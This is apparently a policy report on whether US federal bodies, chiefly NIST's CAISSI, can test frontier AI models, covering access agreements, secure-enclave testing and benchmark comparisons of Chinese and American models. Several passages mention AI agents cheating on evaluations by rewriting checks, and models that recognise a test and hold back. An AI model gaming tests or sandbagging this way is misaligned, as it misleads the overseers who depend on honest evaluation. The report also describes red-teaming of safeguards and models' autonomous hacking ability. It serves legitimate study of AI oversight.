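# Can the US Government Evaluate Frontier AI? Technical Capacity, Its Gaps and the Consequences for Standards

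## What does it take to characterise a frontier AI system?

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most advanced general-purpose AI models for their capabilities, behaviour and risks. Characterising a model means measuring what it can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold, and establishing how uncertain those findings are. The companies that build the models run such tests, and so does the US government, chiefly through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is a small center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, which has no regulatory power. A government that cannot characterise models itself has to take the developer's word, or another country's, when it writes standards, considers laws or buys AI.

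A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the label moves as the technology does. US presidents have set the threshold in two ways. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will apply to new models. A developer can calculate the number of training operations from its plans before training begins. The newer threshold seems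 closer to what people worry about, but nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it until the model has been tested.

A developer chooses a model's architecture, its training data and the score that training should improve. An automated procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the score is good enough. Abilities such as finding flaws in software or planning a chemical synthesis emerge from this adjustment without anyone writing them in, and the weights are not labelled to show what they do. An engineer can calculate a bridge's safe load from the drawings and the known properties of steel, and a load test mostly confirms the calculation. Researchers can make only a partly equivalent calculation for language models. They can forecast fairly well how the average error in predicting text will fall as data and computing power grow, but that average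 is a poor guide to whether the finished model will manage a particular task.

A model's capabilities also depend on its tools and working time, not just its weights. With a web browser, a place to run code and several hours to work, a model can finish jobs that it fails in a chat window. The Japan AI Safety Institute says more broadly, in a set of slides on AI incidents, that behaviour takes shape in operation, through contact with real users, data and tools, and that no one can fully determine it before deployment. Pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, therefore leaves some questions open however well the testers do it.

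### Four things to measure

Capability is what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get its best performance. They call this effort elicitation, and it involves prompts, tools, time and computing power. A tester might, for example, give the model a program with a known security flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave up too early, so a capability score is best read as a lower bound. The score also has sampling error. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks is roughly 50% to 70%, so a model that solves 65 is not clearly better.

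A model's tendencies, as distinct from its capabilities, are what it does unprompted or under pressure when it could do several things. Suppose a tester asks a model to repair a program until the program passes its automatic checks. A capable model can either repair the program or rewrite the checks, and only repeated observation shows how often it rewrites them. CAISSI's staff have written about a similar problem, AI agents that cheat on evaluations, in the research blog on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Tendencies are harder to measure than capabilities because the behaviour may be rare and the model may behave differently in a situation that looks like a test.

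Safeguards are measures that keep people from misusing a model's abilities, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers evaluate them by acting as attackers. For example, a chemist might spend a week trying to get a model to give instructions for a nerve agent, and record how many attempts or hours it took. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. This estimate doesn't cover attackers who find a better method. It also hardly applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can remove much of the refusal training. Any argument that those models are safe therefore has to rely mostly on tests of their capabilities.

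A fourth question is what happens when people use the model. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a model's help than without it. If 12 of 40 novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model, and 6 of another 40 complete it with only a search engine, the uplift is 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 33 points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. Larger trials cost more and take longer, which is a problem when developers release new models every few weeks. The methods are also unsettled. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about how to evaluate uplift.

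A model can rate high on one of these measurements and low on another. It may score very well on questions about biology but give novices little uplift, because the answers are already in textbooks and what novices struggle with is the hands-on lab work. Another model may have a mediocre score and still help a great deal with the one step where most people get stuck. A statement that a model "passed testing" therefore means little unless readers know which of the four the testers measured.

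### Evaluations, standards and regulations

An evaluation is a structured test of one model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards under one set of conditions. A standard is an agreed specification or practice. In this field, it would typically fix the test conditions, such as how many attempts the attackers get, what expertise they need and how the tester reports uncertainty, so that two laboratories can test different models and compare the results. A regulation is a legal duty. For example, a government might forbid the release of any model whose safeguards fail the agreed test and penalise companies that break the rule.

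Each depends on the one before it. If the attack test gives a different result every time somebody runs it, a committee that writes it into a standard passes that inconsistency on to everyone who uses the standard. Without a standard, a law that demands "adequate safeguards" leaves the company and the regulator to argue over what adequate means, probably in court. Legislators can partly avoid this by requiring a developer to publish a safety plan or report incidents, neither of which needs an agreed test of the model. But these rules govern the developer's paperwork and affect the model's behaviour only indirectly.

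The United States has done most of its work on the first two. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires them, and the stated purpose of Executive Order 14409 includes not burdening the industry with heavy regulation. Even the evaluation step is immature by the government's own account. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, states that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A separate NIST report on how to judge whether AI standards work lists testing methods, metrics and basic terminology among the areas that urgently need standardisation.

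It is also unclear how uniform the tests should be. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft framework that NIST released in August 2026. It sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to build an assessment around its own purposes instead of relying on a one-size-fits-all test. A hospital and a bank have different needs, and each would learn more from a test made for it, but the hospital's results may be of little use to the bank. A common method for building tests might make the results somewhat more comparable, though a regulator who wants to set one threshold for everybody would still need a common test.

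### One center under three names

The Commerce Department set up CAISSI within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after Biden's order of that October called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The institute tested new models with the companies that made them and ran a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In May 2025, Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a draft announcement that kept largely the same responsibilities. The name adopted in June was instead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The department also set out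 six tasks that shifted the center's emphasis towards security and foreign competition, giving prominence to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assessing adversaries' models and to resisting burdensome foreign regulation. The center stayed within NIST and still tested models under voluntary agreements. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw a continuation of the core mission. The change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 was almost purely verbal, as the six tasks are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 change gave the center power to compel a test.

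The National (2026) reported that NIST had also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group set up to promote guidelines and standards. The group is now called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and its six task groups continue the work on measurement and evaluation.

The "SI" in CAISSI's name stands for "Super Intelligence", a term introduced by Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) that executive agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial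 intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition would seem to include a spam filter. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the industry usually uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The federal term marks no technical threshold, so "SI system" in a CAISSI document means "AI system".

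That may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its general AI web page *Super intelligence*. Usage elsewhere was still mixed in December, when Giella found "AI" in the descriptions of half of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement. Wiley's lawyers see a practical risk if federal vocabulary diverges from that of international standards and state laws. The risk looks modest while the two terms share one definition, but it would grow if Congress adopted a different one, because nobody can apply a standard that doesn't specify what it covers.

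### What an evaluator needs

Characterising a frontier AI system first requires access to it. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, as CAISI did in 2026 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Most leading American models are closed, so their developers decide what access outsiders get. A tester who has only the public version may mistake a refusal caused by its safeguards for an inability. To measure capability properly, the tester needs a version without those safeguards, and preferably also a view of the model's intermediate reasoning and enough weeks before release for the findings to make a difference.

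The tester also needs people who can use that access. Machine-learning engineers can build and run the test, but judging whether a proposed synthesis would work or an attack on a power company's software is new takes specialists, who are scarce. Computing power is another limit. Running an agent for hours per task, over many tasks with several attempts at each, takes much more of it than a multiple-choice test, and an evaluator who cuts back on it will tend to underestimate the model.

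Evaluators need methods to turn all these runs into a finding, including the choice of tasks, checks against cheating and statistics. CAISSI's news page describes a NIST publication, AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results. For some risks, evaluators also need secure facilities. A tester cannot grade answers about nuclear weapons without knowing the right answers, which are classified, as are the details of many cyber operations. CAISSI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the government has to draw on other agencies for classified ones. Secure facilities also matter to developers, who will hesitate to hand over an unreleased model to anyone who might fail to keep it secure.

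These parts substitute poorly for one another. A tester with money can buy computing power fairly quickly and hire skilled staff more slowly, but cannot buy access to a closed model if the developer refuses. A tester with excellent access but only three employees will probably end up checking the developer's own results, which is useful but falls short of an independent evaluation.

For its findings to count, an evaluator also needs authority and independence. Authority means that somebody has to act on the result or at least answer it. Independence means that the evaluator can report an unwelcome result without losing its access, funding or leadership. CAISI's position is delicate on both points. It relies on voluntary agreements with the companies whose models it tests, and it is also assigned to be industry's main point of contact in government and to defend American technology against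 foreign rules. This does not show that its findings are biased, but judging its authority and independence requires looking beyond the quality of its tests to what happened when a result was inconvenient to a developer or the White House.

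## Which federal bodies test frontier models, and how do they get access?

At least five federal bodies help test frontier models. Testing is the main job of only one, CAISI, which also holds most of the known testing agreements with developers. The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Energy Department's national laboratories and the Pentagon's AI office each have knowledge that CAISI lacks, such as how foreign hackers work or how a nuclear weapon is built. No federal statute expressly lets any of them demand a model for testing, so what they can learn depends a good deal on what companies agree to share.

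### CAISSI's six tasks

NIST lists six tasks for the center:

1. Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and other evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition.
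4. Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger.
5. Coordinate evaluation work with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, and work with NIST staff to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

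A recruitment page from December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, gives more detail on the tests. The cybersecurity tests cover finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them and automating other cyber work. In chemistry and biology, CAISI evaluates computational abilities, such as predicting and designing biological molecules. Testers can do this without a laboratory, but they learn less about whether a novice could make anything dangerous. The center also tests how easily attackers can hijack AI agents or get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

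The second task covers only unclassified work, so CAISI can test whether a model finds a flaw in public software, but it wouldn't lead a test that compares the model's attack with a secret NSA technique. Nuclear weapons are missing from the named risks, probably for the same reason. The list also doesn't direct CAISI to study how American models behave unprompted, although its staff have done some of this in their work on agents that cheat.

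CAISI's reporting line may be changing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director.

### What the other agencies bring

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff can compare an attack devised by a model with foreign hackers' secret methods. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models pass the classified cyber threshold and so count as covered frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the director both sets and applies the standard, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA's AI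 Security Center, founded in 2023, has the narrower job of advising defence contractors and the operators of sensitive government systems on protecting AI from theft and tampering. It mostly publishes guidance, not test results.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian agencies' networks and works with the companies that run power grids, water systems and hospitals. It knows more than the other agencies about which software these organisations use and how slowly some of them fix it, which partly determines how much damage a model could do. CISA can also order civilian agencies to fix a known flaw, which neither CAISI nor the NSA can do. Its only known role in testing models is helping to design the classified benchmark.

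Many of the people who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department's laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The department's nuclear security agency has worked directly with Anthropic since 2024 to assess its models for nuclear risks, so CAISI does not handle every arrangement with a developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the laboratories also have biologists, chemists and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The supercomputers could run long tests that CAISI would struggle to pay for, but only on models whose weights the department has permission to install on them.

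In August 2026 NIST announced a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science under the Genesis Mission, a White House plan to use AI to double the productivity and influence of American research within ten years. The two agencies will coordinate in areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST is contributing a pair of two-year projects with the nonprofit MITRE. One aims to increase drone production tenfold with the help of AI, and the other to develop AI agents that detect and counter cyberthreats to infrastructure. The announcement doesn't mention testing frontier models. The memorandum may make it easier for the agencies to share staff or computers later, but as far as the announcement shows, it doesn't give CAISI access to the supercomputers or weapons experts at the department's laboratories.

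The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office can test a model on military work, with military users and military data. A commander couldn't judge from a general coding or biology score whether a model summarises intelligence reports reliably. As a buyer, the office can also write testing terms into its contracts. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

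That leverage is of little use when the government and a developer are in dispute. The government can lose access to a model through its own disputes as well as through a developer's refusal. The Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) links to an earlier report that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model amid the dispute.

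The agencies contribute some of their expertise to CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. At its launch in November 2024, the group included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, CISA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the group, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A laboratory chemist could therefore help grade answers from a model that only CAISI has an agreement to test. How often this happens isn't public.

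### From two agreements to five

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI. The memoranda set up a framework for the center to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two sides would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and CAISI planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. A memorandum of understanding usually records what each side intends to do and is hard to enforce in court.

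In outline, the developer decides when a model is ready to share and gives the testers access, typically on its own servers. CAISI runs its tests and tells the developer what it found. The developer then decides what to change and when to release the model, and CAISI has no veto at any point.

By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both memoranda to fit the commerce secretary's new directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were continuing under the updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Neither the old nor the new texts appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies now share more or less than they did in 2024.

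CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, covering joint research and testing before and after release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models will be tested in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, which leaves open how much of it happens. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

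The announcement was the fullest official account of what developers hand over, but by 11 May the Commerce Department had removed it from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The announcement was still missing from CAISI's NIST news list in early December, though a NIST e-mail bulletin preserves the text. The agreements themselves seem to have survived, since in late June The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, still listed all three companies among those that had agreed to give early access.

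### What developers share and withhold

A tester can have several kinds of access to a closed model, and the public record confirms only some of them for CAISSI.

| Kind of access | What it lets a tester do | Does CAISSI get it for closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the model | Test the model much as users will meet it, with its safeguards on | Yes, before and after release |
| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | Measure capability with fewer refusals in the way | Frequently, according to NIST |
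| Reasoning traces | Read the model's intermediate working, which may reveal cheating or awareness of a test | Not publicly confirmed |
| Internal logs | See how the model behaved in training and in the company's own use | Not publicly confirmed |
| Weights | Train the model further, study its internals and run it on government computers | Not publicly confirmed |

In some projects, companies have given testers more than access to an interface. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, and that both companies published posts about the resulting improvements. Anthropic said it gave the testers versions of its systems with different levels of protection, documents on how its safeguards worked, and live scores from the automatic filters, called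 classifiers, that flag dangerous requests. The scores let testers see how close a failed attack came to succeeding and adjust it.

Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer can probably withhold weights, reasoning traces or logs, or share them for one model and not the next. Its reasons may be understandable, because anyone who steals the weights has the whole product, rivals can use reasoning traces to train a competing model, and logs may contain customers' data. But withholding them makes test results harder to interpret. If a model fails a hacking task and testers can't read its reasoning, they may not know whether it lacked the skill or recognised the test and held back. They also learn little without the logs about what the model does inside the company, where staff may use it for weeks before the public does.

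Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so testing a model on one requires installing its weights on computers inside the network. Even then, the developer and the government can agree that testers may only send the model questions, without opening or copying its files.

The White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 has its own terms of access, which the administration doesn't plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release and that a mix of administration officials will run the review rather than a single agency. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may face limits on using it. The government reportedly wants models as close to launch-ready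 as possible. That makes it more likely that the tested model is the one people will use, but testing an earlier version would leave more time to respond to a bad result.

### Testing without exposing secrets

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the questions in a weapons test could train its model to do well on them, and leaked questions might help somebody build the weapon. In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory works with an outside party. Its partner is OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for computing across organisations. They will study how to run evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

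The project will use PySyft, OpenMined's main software. In its basic form, a data owner keeps its data on its own server, and an outside researcher writes code using dummy data and submits the code. The owner checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes using PySyft to test an AI model in a setup where neither side is supposed to see the other's confidential material.

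Hardware can give stronger protection. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, a collaboration between OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI, turn to secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. An evaluation in an enclave would typically go as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output.
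2. The chip issues a cryptographic certificate showing that the enclave is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends its weights in encrypted form, and the tester sends its questions in the same way.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

This works best for a fixed set of questions with known answers. It is harder with an agent that needs tools and hours of working time, or with a human attacker who has to read each reply before trying something else. If the testers receive only a score, they can't check the transcripts to see whether the model cheated or a broken tool caused a failure. They could agree to release the transcripts too, but those might expose the questions. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker.

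CAISI's cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined gives it new methods but no new models to test, because OpenMined doesn't build frontier models. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI, including AI's effect on productivity. CAISI has other partners with specialised roles, including the evaluation company Scale AI and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government.

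### When a developer declines

A developer that refuses to take part faces no legal penalty. Quartz (2026) reported that a Commerce Department spokesman confirmed in June 2026 that CAISSI's agreements are voluntary. Executive Order 14409 creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. The company can therefore release its model untested. CAISSI can test the public version after release, but by then the model is also available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

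The government has other ways to put pressure on companies. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Anthropic found the order so impractical that it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web describes the invitation to submit models as the mild end of a spectrum, with this order at the harsh end. The comparison is limited, because Anthropic received the order despite having had a testing agreement since 2024. A company deciding whether to sign could reasonably conclude either that cooperation keeps officials friendly or that it gives them findings to act on.

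According to the same report, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement that June, and officials had been e-mailing the company to press it to submit its most capable models. A spokesman said Meta hoped to sign soon. Outsiders could download Meta's earlier Llama models and test them without asking, but in April the company released Muse Spark as a closed model, which made an agreement more important.

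Meta has since joined two arrangements, but neither is a testing agreement with CAISSI. It attended the August meeting where, Nolan reports, the companies present accepted the White House framework. On 29 September it signed a White House accord with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories promised internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the auditor is not necessarily a government tester. As of early December, neither Meta nor CAISSI appears to have announced a signed agreement between them.

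Nvidia and Amazon also develop models but are not among the five companies CAISI has named as partners. They may have unannounced agreements, since the government has shown little interest in keeping a public list. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have no known agreements either. CAISI can run their open-weight models on its own computers, which gives it fuller access than it is known to have to any closed American model. But it can do so only after release, when anyone can download them. The August framework also appears not to cover open-weight models.

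## What have the government's evaluations found?

Most of what the federal government has published about frontier models is about Chinese ones. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISSI published at least six reports, all under its earlier name, CAISI, and all about models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. By its measurements, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about eight months in spring 2026 and by somewhat less that summer. They had become cheap for what they could do, and their safeguards were generally weaker. The reports include American models for comparison, but some of the most serious findings are about those models.

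### From joint tests to Chinese models

The first public results cover two American models. On 19 November 2024, UK AISI announced that it and the American center had jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. A month later the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development. The scores matter little now because later models have long overtaken these two, but both governments had named the models, described their tests and published the results. Judging by NIST's list of the center's news, the center hasn't published a report devoted to an American model since.

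The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared two months later. The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public. The center had built others with universities and federal agencies, and developers are less likely to have trained on the answers to those.

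The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. NIST said it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking, though the gaps varied widely in size. CAISI published the scores side by side that December. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software for the model to fix, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the problems and V3.1 solved 54.8%. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Opus 4 led by about one point. In the press release, the commerce secretary summarized the results as "American AI dominates", which describes the hacking scores much better than the exam scores.

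The result also depends on the choice of American models. Gpt-oss, the only one of the four that anyone can download, solved 42.6% of the SWE-bench problems, well behind DeepSeek's V3.1. On this evidence, only America's closed models led DeepSeek in software engineering.

The December scores came with the center's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. The center judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description is fair for Cybench, where both models scored 40.0%, but loose for the uneven results overall. Kimi scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, and it slightly beat GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament. In 2026 the center began to express the gap between models in months.

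### How the center arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it lagged behind the American frontier by about eight months. The center ran the model on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's scores to check the configuration.

For tasks that take many steps, each model ran in the same simple agent program, which let it use a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. The limit was 1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for the hacking exercises and for PortBench, the center's own programming test, and 500,000 for SWE-bench. Tokens that a model read counted less toward the limit than tokens it wrote.

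These are the scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two of the American models:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and doctoral-level science questions | 74% | 72% | 79% |
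| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

To turn nine percentages into one number, the center borrowed item response theory from exam research. Each model is a student with ability θ, and each task is an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

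p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center fitted abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It reports ability on a stretched scale where an extra 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 by 199 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1. GPT-5.5 leads it by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

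In the last step, the center converts points into months by plotting each model's score against its release date and finding when the American frontier was at DeepSeek V4's level. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, performed at about that level. If the American frontier gained the remaining 460 points in those eight months, it rose by nearly 60 points a month, so the margin of ±28 on DeepSeek's score corresponds to only about two weeks.

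The choice of benchmarks makes a much bigger difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In six of the nine rows above, V4 also beats Opus 4.6 or comes within about five points of it. The longer lag comes from the hacking exercises, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, where V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. The center gives equal weight to five subject areas, and in this evaluation hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each. Together with PortBench, those two benchmarks carry roughly half the weight in V4's overall score.

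These findings deserve to be taken seriously because PortBench and the puzzle set are not public, so DeepSeek can hardly have trained on the answers, and the center committed to its suite before it saw any results. But the hacking score of 32% is partly an estimate, because the center ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the exercises and inferred the rest. A single ability score also does not show that the model beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trails it by 16 points in rewriting programs. A lag of about eight months seems a fair summary of the results on this suite, but a buyer who wanted help with mathematics would notice hardly any lag.

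### Hacking ability in the summer of 2026

The center finished its next assessment three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability, lags of about six and four months. The center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release.

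A four-month lag is a poor guide to the gap in ability when the frontier has just jumped. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and scores models on how far they get towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, scored 57.2%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, the center measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8, a difference well outside the margins of error.

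Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so network defenders had a government estimate a few days before the weights were due. Without the developer's help, an outside evaluator can't be useful much earlier than that. But the early assessment was limited. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only a few tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

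Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with 21.4% in the center's report two weeks earlier, and the institutes did not explain the difference. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

The institutes also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that UK AISI uses in its own evaluations. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the most capable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts.

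The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. One success in ten attempts establishes the ability, but is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation is easier than most real targets because nobody defends it, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and its designers left a route to the goal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

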